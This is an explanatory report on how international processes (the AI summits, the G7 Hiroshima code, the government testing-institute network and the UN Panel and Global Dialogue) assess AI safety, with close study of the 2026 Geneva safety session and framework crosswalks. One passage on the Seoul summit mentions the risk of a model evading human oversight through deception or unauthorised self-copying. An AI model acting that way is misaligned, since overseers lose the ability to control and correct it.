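# How international multi-stakeholder processes assess the state of AI safety and identify gaps

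## The processes, their mandates and what a baseline is

Since late 2023, governments have set up several international processes to assess how safe artificial intelligence (AI) is and identify gaps. They include four summits, the first at Bletchley Park in England; a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of large advanced economies drew up; a network of government testing institutes; and two United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. None of them can give orders to companies or states. They produce declarations, reports, test results and summaries, whose value depends on how they were produced and what AI was compared against.

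A multi-stakeholder process is a standing or recurring process in which governments take part alongside companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states remain the decisive actors, even where the line between them and other participants looks blurred. States set the agenda, negotiate the text and carry out any resulting non-binding commitments. The Global Dialogue fits this account. Any organisation or individual could send a written submission before the Geneva meeting, but two ambassadors chaired the meeting and wrote the summary.

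### Baselines, indicators and gaps

Identifying gaps requires comparing the present state with a baseline, which is an agreed statement of minimum good practice or of starting conditions. An indicator is an observable fact used to judge whether practice meets an item of the baseline.

Suppose the residents of a building with twelve flats agree that every flat should have a working smoke alarm. This is their baseline. It is hard to tell from the hallway whether an alarm works, so their indicator is whether it sounds when someone presses the test button. A neighbour goes round and hears nine alarms. The three silent flats are a practice gap, a difference between the baseline and what people actually do, and three new alarms would close it. If nobody has ever found out whether the sound wakes a child asleep in a back bedroom, that missing knowledge is an evidence gap, and closing it requires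 a trial rather than more alarms.

The example has the same weaknesses as real assessments. Pressing the button may show only that the battery and the horn work, so a flat that passes on this indicator could still burn. The number of gaps also depends on the baseline. If the residents had agreed to require sprinklers, all twelve flats might have failed.

People at the AI summits have discussed baselines and indicators, though not always by those names. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise, "measured in an observable and reproducible way". The permitted failure rate would be a baseline item, and the measured rate would be its indicator. Six months later, ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model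 would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The processes still have no shared baseline, which is why a session co-lead in Geneva proposed one.

"Gap" has other uses in this field. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, published by a UN advisory body in September 2024, sorts gaps into representation, coordination and implementation. These are faults in governance, and they concern who is represented, whether the many initiatives fit together, and whether anyone acts on them. They matter, but a world that closed all three could still have unsafe AI systems, so it helps to check which sense of "gap" a UN document uses.

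### Who convenes what

The first of these processes was the series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023 with about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. There, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration. They also backed an independent report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is now the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of countries and the leading developers agreed that states should test new models before release. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of a leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024, and 27 countries and the EU as signatories of a ministerial statement. China is on neither list. Companies also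 made Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the British thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Both endorsed the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and describes voluntary commitments. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the next summit is planned for Geneva in 2027.

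The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that researches economics and policy, runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow the code. The OECD also maintains a set of AI principles and a policy observatory. At the Seoul summit, leaders supported putting the code into operation and noted the company commitments alongside it, so the summit and G7 tracks overlap.

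The network of government institutes also grew out of the summits. Britain announced the first AI safety institute at Bletchley, and leaders at Seoul said they intended to link such institutes, which might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. The network dates from 2024, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the network's first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. China is not a member, so only governments on one side of the field's main rivalry carry out the joint tests.

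The UN process began a few days before the Bletchley summit. The Secretary-General convened 39 experts from 33 countries on 26 October 2023 for a twelve-month term, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Their final report, released in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue on AI, among other things. That same month, UN member states promised to create both bodies in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation whose fifth and last objective is better international governance of AI. They left the design of the two bodies open. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, settled it on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

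### What resolution 79/325 creates, and its limits

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, not as delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. All must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both as candidates and throughout their terms. Their main task is to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On the ordinary reading of that phrase, the Panel may report what research shows about a policy's effects but may not tell governments to adopt it.

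A second limit, which has had less attention, is that the Panel's assessments are to synthesise and analyse existing research, with no mandate to run experiments or demand data from companies. The UN secretariat must support the Panel within existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. The Panel can therefore identify an evidence gap and describe it with authority, but others have to fill it.

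The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Participants hear the Panel's report and discuss seven themes, and the meeting closes with a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The resolution doesn't ban binding rules, but it gives the Dialogue no power to make them. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue says it is deliberately "not a negotiating forum", so that every country can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation. As a result, the co-chairs' summary binds nobody, and participants don't have to agree that it is accurate.

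One paragraph does point towards agreement between states. It requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" of AI governance. Companies and civil society may contribute, but the agreement is between governments. The result then goes into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

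The last limit concerns military AI, and diplomats tightened it during the drafting. The preamble of the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the resolution itself as focused on the non-military domain. The final preamble extends the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The summits have a similar rule. A note at the head of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text, confines it to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The UN and summit accounts of how safe AI is therefore exclude weapons and targeting systems.

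### The vote on the Panel

The resolution passed without a vote, although the United States was willing to request one that day. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against. The United States did not openly break with the majority over AI until February 2026, when it requested a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position.

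The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the American objections to the Panel and the Dialogue. The delegate invoked sovereignty and called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

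The objection misdescribes resolution 79/325, since neither body can regulate or dictate anything. It has more merit as a worry about where the 2027 consultations might lead. It was an objection to the UN doing this work at all, since the Panel had not yet published any findings to dispute. The United States and Paraguay both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit the following week, so they were not rejecting every international text on AI. Two American academics sit on the Panel (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026), but they speak only for themselves.

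Other delegations had narrower concerns. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree and publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. China asked them to treat capacity-building in developing countries as a core issue. These requests reflect somewhat different priorities, and 40 part-time experts producing one report a year may struggle to meet them all.

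### The several meanings of "AI safety"

The processes also mean different things by safety, a deeper difficulty that China's request reflects. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged that bias, privacy and fairness are critically important. The joint agenda at the end, however, deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments feared that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", above all through cyberattacks and biotechnology. Some of those present disagreed with these priorities, and the chair's summary mentions suggestions that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

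At Seoul, ministers singled out two severe risks. A model could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers also treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. By New Delhi, the list of goals had grown to seven pillars, covering skills, science, energy use and access to computing, among other things. The New Delhi declaration calls one pillar "Secure and Trusted AI" but does not use the word "safety".

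The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is weak evidence that the network's work has changed. In 2026 its Canadian member was still writing about which details of chemical, biological and nuclear tests evaluators should keep secret.

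The UN processes have the widest scope. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of the Dialogue's seven themes, alongside others such as capacity gaps, human rights and open-source models. According to Dickinson's summary in *AI explained*, the risks covered in the UN Panel's preliminary report include sexually explicit deepfakes, harm to mental health, fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems and data centre emissions.

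Results from these processes are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a country might have strict rules on chatbots for children but no means of testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. It would have done a good deal on several of the UN's themes and barely started on the Bletchley agenda. A developer might have the opposite record. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether AI had become safer in a given year because they counted different harms.

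### The kinds of evidence

The processes also differ in how they gather information. A survey cannot replace a laboratory test, and neither can show what a government would accept in a negotiation.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | UN co-chairs and secretariat, from submissions and meetings | What do those taking part think is missing? |
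| Comparison of frameworks | Researchers, standards bodies, international organisations | Which practices do existing rules and codes already share? |
| Scientific synthesis | Expert groups such as the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report | What does published research show, and where is it thin? |
| Surveys and readiness assessments | Researchers, international organisations, governments | What do experts expect, and which institutions does a country have? |
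| Company reports and outside scoring | AI developers; independent groups that grade them | What do companies say they do, and how much of it can outsiders confirm? |
| Joint testing | Government institutes | How does a given model behave under set conditions? |
| Incident studies | Keepers of incident databases, investigators, companies | What has already gone wrong in use? |

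## Consultation: how the UN Global Dialogue turns many views into findings

A consultation asks people who work on a problem, or live with it, what they think is going wrong and what should happen next. It can reveal gaps that no expert thought to look for. The hard part is reducing thousands of opinions to a few pages. For the first Global Dialogue, the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had to summarize 1,532 written submissions and two days of speeches. Their 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary, published on 8 September 2026, names four areas of "emerging convergence".

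### Submissions and clusters

Preparations took eight months, and from January 2026 the co-chairs consulted governments and other groups online, in person and in writing. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), the co-chairs also asked how the Dialogue itself should work, which existing initiatives it should build on and what it could add to them. Written submissions closed on 30 April. Respondents chose among the seven themes of resolution 79/325 and had 300 words to explain their choice. One submission came from CCG, a research centre at an Indian law university, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that works on human rights in technology (CCG and GNI, 2026).

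Accounts of the number of submissions vary slightly. The official count is 1,532, which seems to exclude duplicates, since the United Nations FAQ uses the word "unique". In the automatic transcript of the opening session, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a presenter announces "over 50 1,600 written contributions", which is probably a garbled "over 1,500". Tammsaar told reporters that day that there were more than 1,500, according to the transcript of United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

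More than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Aneja and Gupta find this striking, and it is compared with the G7 or the early AI summits. But roughly three-quarters of the world's people live on those two continents, so their share of submissions isn't large relative to population. People also choose whether to answer a consultation, so the percentages don't measure world opinion.

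The co-chairs then grouped the seven themes into four clusters, which they had proposed while the submission form was already in circulation. The clusters covered AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. UN Web TV's *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the safety cluster combined two of the original themes, safe AI systems and interoperability. Interoperability means that countries with different rules can recognise and use one another's terms, tests and reports. Open-source software and open models had been a separate theme in the resolution, but they appear in no cluster's title.

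Each cluster had two co-leads, one from a government and one from outside government. The United Nations invited volunteers, asking for ministers or people of similar rank from states and senior representatives from other organisations. Speakers signed up through a separate process, in which governments used the UN's own electronic system and everyone else filled in an online form (López and Tammsaar, 2026, *Co-chairs' letter*).

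### Attendance

Published attendance figures differ by almost a factor of two.

| Account | People | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar to the press, 6 July | more than 4,000 | unclear in the transcript | 1,800 |
| Tammsaar's closing speech, 7 July | more than 4,200 registered | nearly 170 | 1,800 |
| Both co-chairs at a follow-up meeting, 8 July | 2,200 | more than 100 | not given |
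| UN's later official account | more than 3,000 | 163 | more than 1,000 |

The last row is the best estimate of attendance. It comes from the UN's FAQ, and CADE, a civil society project, gives the same numbers in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The larger figures seem to count registrations. In his closing speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar spoke of "registered participants". *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), repeats the number but omits the word "registered". If both counts are right, as many as 1,200 people registered but did not come, though some may have followed online.

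The figure of 2,200 matches neither count. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of the meeting on 8 July, gives the figure without explaining it.

The Dialogue drew 163 delegations, and 30 UN members did not attend. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or on its edges. They consider this a serious weakness because of the country's influence on the AI industry and on other governments.

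### Inside the safety session

The safety cluster met for just under three hours on the second morning. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI co-led it. Finlay proposed that each Dialogue measure the field against a shared baseline. Readers can follow the procedure step by step in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, although the UN does not treat it as an official record.

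After the co-leads' opening remarks, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave a short talk on the problems caused by incompatible national rules. Five panellists then had three minutes each. Governments and other organisations alternated in making statements from the floor, with a timer on the screens and microphones that switched off when it ran out. The facilitators then asked everyone to find a stranger and spend four minutes agreeing on one priority for the co-leads to report. A second panel of five and a second round of statements followed. At the end, people wrote their priorities on sticky notes to hand in at the door.

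Twenty-one speakers took part, ten for governments and eleven for others, including UN bodies, companies, a standards organisation and a human rights group. The co-leads called at least nine more who did not come forward, among them Austria, Botswana, Iran and Mastercard. The microphone cut out just as the speaker for the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for the world's post, began to describe the agency's work on AI. Bilge Demirköz, a member of the UN Panel, ran out of time as she turned to who bears the greatest burden from fragmented rules, but she answered that question in her one minute of closing remarks.

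Only the sticky notes gave everyone in the room a say. But people handed them in on their way out, after Finlay had presented the session's takeaways. She promised to use the notes in later reports to the co-chairs, but neither she nor the facilitators described any way of counting them.

### Five takeaways and four convergences

Finlay's takeaways were these:

1. Developers of safety frameworks too often lack the evidence they need to shape them.
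2. Countries need a shared minimum baseline, built on existing global frameworks.
3. Interoperability is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and it should rest on human rights, sound science and frameworks that more than a few powerful nations have helped to write.
4. Inclusion and openness are partly technical matters, which call for open benchmarks and attention to many languages.
5. Trust has to come from verification, through independent testing and through disclosure that includes incident reporting.

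Numbers 1, 2 and 5 closely match the recommendations Finlay made at the start of the session, before the panellists or other participants spoke. She may still have summarised the discussion fairly. Latvia's delegate asked for governance that rests on shared, verifiable evidence, UN officials speaking for five country offices wanted a common floor based on rights, and a Mexican academic wanted binding minimum standards. But because Finlay arrived with her own proposals, people who weren't there can't tell from her summary how much support those proposals had.

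That afternoon, the co-leads of all four clusters had two minutes each to report to a closing plenary called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Jovan Kurbalija, who co-led the cluster on divides, had counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words, including 35 uses of "knowledge" and 63 of "data". If the transcript is right, he concluded from these counts that knowledge was possibly more important. No other co-leads reported a measurement of their cluster's discussion. Tammsaar's closing speech still included a good deal from the safety session, namely the scientific evidence base, a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards.

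The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in the Summary, which are broader. In the first, the co-chairs observe that AI holds great promise and has wide-ranging effects, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate because every country belongs to it.

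The first three areas correspond closely to the clusters on opportunities, divides and human rights. The safety cluster, which also covered interoperability, has no area of its own. Interoperability appears in the fourth area, where the co-chairs write of "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but the shorter version in the UN's FAQ omits that phrase. Child protection is the closest to a safety finding. None of the four areas includes Finlay's points about evidence for safety frameworks, a minimum baseline or independent testing.

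The co-chairs may have considered ideas that they left off the list, because the list names points of agreement and is only part of an 18-page document. The baseline was not an obscure suggestion, since the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for common baselines for frontier systems on the first morning. The co-chairs may have left it out because even a non-binding summary must be acceptable to 163 delegations, which can more easily agree that cooperation is good than that a particular test is necessary. The four areas are the part of the Summary that the UN repeats elsewhere, and anyone relying on them to identify gaps in AI safety would find very few.

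### Following one proposal: shared incident reporting

Several people in the safety session wanted countries to share reports of AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm or nearly does. This idea is specific enough to follow from one stage to the next.

Bogantes first raised AI incident reporting as one of five things countries should work on before the 2027 Dialogue. On the first panel, an adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry explained that various monitors track AI failures, but separately and voluntarily, and that there is no legal duty to report. When a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same thing happens in theirs. The adviser spent more time describing this gap than proposing a way to close it.

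Latvia's delegate proposed a minimum level of compatibility between countries' incident reports and said the reports should also cover corrupted training data. People collecting text for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a disinformation network, and they had no channel for warning others. The Centre for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology called for structured incident reporting that works at the grassroots, so that no community is left out. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, added that a report should include information about the person harmed as well as the model, and nobody spoke against any of these proposals.

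By the end of the session, the idea of incident reporting had already become simpler. One of Bogantes's ten closing points kept almost all of the Emirati adviser's reasoning, that shared reporting would allow lessons from a failure in one country to prevent the same harm in another. Finlay's takeaways included incident reporting as an example of disclosure. Neither co-lead mentioned reports of corrupted data, reporting at the grassroots or details about victims.

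In the afternoon, Bogantes again included incident reporting, this time in one sentence with shared evaluation methods and joint trials of new systems under regulators' supervision. Finlay's two-minute report and Tammsaar's closing speech both left out incident reporting. The four areas of convergence do not include it either, and the closest idea in them is a general call for "knowledge-sharing".

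So a proposal that at least five people had raised, with no recorded opposition, reached the closing plenary only in the report of someone who had raised it herself. It was also one of the session's more useful results. The Emirati adviser had identified a practice gap with a fairly clear remedy, whereas "knowledge-sharing" doesn't specify who should tell whom about what. The co-chairs received another reminder before they published, when five coalitions of civil society groups issued a joint account of the Dialogue on 31 July, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Among other things, the coalitions asked governments to converge on shared human rights frameworks for incident reporting.

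### Priorities, disagreements and untested claims

The method works fairly well for finding out what participants want. Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia each told the safety session that interoperability must not mean one set of rules for everybody. Their statements are good evidence of what those governments would resist in a negotiation, which laboratory research could not have shown.

The session also revealed real disagreements. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, wanted AI to follow the example of civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Australia's delegate said that a single approach for all countries would not be effective. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, complained that people think of catastrophic risks when they hear "safe AI". In his view, the most widespread harm is already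 here, because people can no longer tell what is real. Later the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report argued that dealing with severe risks from the most capable systems, including help with biological weapons, can't be put off indefinitely. Both could be right, but their concerns compete for the same money and attention.

Little of this reached the closing summaries. Bogantes in effect settled the first dispute in Australia's favour by concluding that good governance does not depend on uniformity. Neither co-lead mentioned the second dispute. Tammsaar told the closing plenary that the Summary must reflect both the convergence and the diversity of views. That is the right aim, because a list of agreements alone would omit much of what a consultation is useful for finding.

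The method cannot establish whether AI systems are safe. Nobody in the session tested a model, investigated an incident or checked the speakers' claims. Latvia's delegate, for instance, said that AI in Latvia detects strokes with 93% accuracy. A doctor would want to know how many strokes it misses, how many healthy people it flags and which patients the figure comes from, but a format of alternating statements leaves no room for such questions.

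The session also did not give speakers different weights. The Universal Postal Union, with 192 member states, was in the same speaking queue as a cable company from Dubai. This is reasonable in a forum meant to hear from everyone, but it makes the number of speakers in favour of a proposal weak evidence of its support among states, companies or the public.

### Visas, costs and speaking time

Some people with views to contribute could not attend. Geetha Raju, who was to speak on incident reporting for the Indian centre, could not get a visa at short notice. A colleague read her statement and added that his having to do so demonstrated the problem. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who co-led the human rights cluster, told the closing plenary that visa refusals had kept two more people away. She said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to be there, while some others had spent only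 €200. She gave no source for these figures, but the general point is hard to dispute. She also said that her cluster had heard from no AI workers, although their conditions were one of its subjects.

Finlay thanked Raju's colleague for raising the issue and included visas in her closing remarks. To help with costs, the UN has a fund for participants from developing countries. Its contributors in 2026 were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The FAQ does not give the number of people they helped. Money would not have solved Raju's problem, because the host country decides who may enter.

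Not everyone who did arrive got to speak. The co-chairs ended the segment for governments with speakers still waiting, apologised, and later invited everyone, including those who had spoken, to email their statements. An emailed statement can inform the Summary, but no other delegation hears it or has a chance to respond.

The five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs' stewardship but had many complaints. They wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that there was little direct exchange between governments and other participants. The alternating speakers' list probably contributed to the limited exchange, because it lets both groups speak without requiring either to answer the other. The coalitions also asked the organisers to confirm speakers' places explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Poor communication might explain why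 some speakers did not come forward in the safety session, though the co-leads gave no reason for their absence.

### Two other meetings in Geneva

A year earlier, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had organised a meeting with a very similar name, the AI Governance Dialogue. It took place on 10 July 2025 during the ITU's AI for Good summit, with co-chairs from the United Arab Emirates and France. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports that ministers joined more than 10,000 stakeholders from around 170 countries, although that number may well cover the whole summit. The day also included a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests, whose names the ITU published.

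The 2025 co-chairs distilled the discussion themselves into "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offers as possible input for the UN Dialogue. That later meeting had a mandate from the General Assembly, but it also relied on two co-chairs to decide how to summarize what thousands of people had said.

The day after the UN Dialogue, 180 people met at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, for a day of sessions organised by civil society groups, academics and UN bodies. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the report on these sessions, breaks down attendance by group, which the UN's own figures do not, so readers can take the mix into account when weighing the findings. The participants were 70 people from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives,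 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. Since civil society made up almost four in ten participants and governments about one in ten, it is unsurprising that they pressed for red lines and legal duties on developers.

The breakdown doesn't let outsiders match opinions to sectors, because the groups that discussed the Dialogue met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. According to the organisers, these groups agreed that international AI governance has created places to talk but has not made clear how contributions from outside government shape the results.

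The incident-reporting proposal is an example of this, since its supporters cannot tell from the four areas of convergence why it is missing. The co-chairs could answer the complaint with a table of recurring proposals, showing how many submissions included each one and how the co-chairs handled it. The UN has put the submissions online, so an outside group could count the proposals itself.

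## Comparing frameworks to build a shared baseline

Rebecca Finlay's proposed baseline is meant to show how far current practice falls short, whereas counting proposals would show only what people want from the Dialogue. According to the United Nations transcript of the safety session, she asked participants to define good practice together, track progress against it and assess at each Dialogue what is still missing. She wanted the baseline to rest on human rights frameworks and on commitments that already have wide support. For the most severe risks, and for vulnerable groups such as children, she favoured precautionary action on the advice of independent experts.

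António Guterres called for common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the United Nations' text of his speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He also proposed a rule that no company should deploy a system children can access without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight.

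In September, Finlay (2026) and her co-lead, Paula Bogantes Zamora, published a fuller list of source texts in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. They want the UN to build the baseline from the OECD AI Principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the ISO and NIST standards that engineers already use. Each country could then see the existing minimum and decide what to work on first.

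### What the source frameworks require

The 2019 OECD AI Principles apply to governments and to anyone who builds or runs AI systems. They state in very general terms that systems should be fair, transparent, robust and secure, and that the people responsible should answer for them. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's head, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that 50 countries had adopted them (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)). UNESCO's Recommendation is mainly for governments, which should protect human rights and assess AI's ethical effects. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists two tools that go with it, one for assessing a country's readiness and one for assessing ethical impact.

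Two of the texts are for companies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to identify and reduce risks before and after release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the EU AI Act with the main AI texts from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and NIST, the US standards agency. Both bodies write for organisations of any kind. To earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must set up a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. The certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no certificate.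 Organisations that follow it choose how to govern, map, measure and manage their risks.

All six sources on Bogantes and Finlay's list are voluntary. The list omits the binding EU AI Act, perhaps because a UN baseline copied from European law would immediately lose the support of much of the developing world. The sources also assign duties to different parties. An impact assessment is the government's job in one text and the company's in another, so a baseline that only says "assess impacts" would let each wait for the other to do it.

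### How a crosswalk works

Anyone combining these texts must first work out where they already agree. The usual method is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks from its framework to several ISO standards and to guidelines from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. Japan and NIST published their crosswalk in two stages, covering terminology first and concepts five months later.

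Items in different frameworks rarely match one to one. In a crosswalk that Microsoft supplied to NIST, one item, on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs, corresponds to three ISO clauses covering general planning, risk assessment and risk treatment.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, explain the procedure in unusual detail. They wanted one set of controls for transport systems that would cover ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. They split the three texts into 154 requirements small enough to assess separately, and noted what evidence would show that someone had met each one. Then they put pairs of requirements through three tests:

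- **Intent:** do both call for the same action on the same thing? A rule about datasets never matches a rule about suppliers, however similar the wording.
- **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor checking either requirement?
- **Strictness:** would everyone who meets one requirement automatically meet the other?

Suppose one text requires a company to log its system's decisions, and another requires it to log them and keep the logs for five years. The two requirements have the same intent, and a five-year log would meet both. But a company that deletes its logs every month meets only the first, so a careful crosswalk records a partial match. If a third text doesn't mention logs at all, the crosswalk records a gap. That gap is between the texts and doesn't show whether companies keep logs.

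Butt and colleagues combined the 154 requirements into 12 controls, generally keeping the stricter version when one requirement was stricter than another. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires "documented information" in general terms, while the AI Act lists what the documents must contain, so the combined control follows the Act. Neither text was stricter overall on human oversight, so they kept the requirements of both.

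Much of the result depends on the judgement of the people who matched requirements to controls, and the team has not yet checked whether other coders would make the same matches. Their software confirmed that all 154 requirements link to a control, but not that the links are right. They also excluded eight AI Act obligations that concern outside bodies, such as the authorities that police the market, and reported them as uncovered. Excluding these obligations makes sense for an engineer's to-do list but would be strange for a safety baseline, because outside checks are a large part of what Finlay wants.

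Dhiman objects more broadly that matching clauses can hide differences in legal force, in who or what the rules govern, and in the idea of risk. The AI Act treats a credit-scoring system as high-risk because its purpose appears on a list, whereas an organisation using the NIST framework measures the risk in context and might reach a different answer. The Emirati adviser told the Geneva session that no two regulators currently mean the same thing by high-risk AI. A crosswalk could mark "classify systems by risk" as a full match between two countries that would put the same chatbot in different classes.

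Crosswalks also go out of date. Butt and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's high-risk obligations, with a footnote about a proposed delay. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to defer these obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The Hiroshima and ASEAN frameworks

In the Dialogue itself, the closest thing to a crosswalk came from Japan. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to a Japanese ministry, told the safety session that Japan was mapping the Hiroshima framework onto that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with particular help from Singapore. The mapping had revealed some gaps but many more similarities, and he attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences between countries. He thought other pairs of national or regional frameworks could be mapped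 in the same way.

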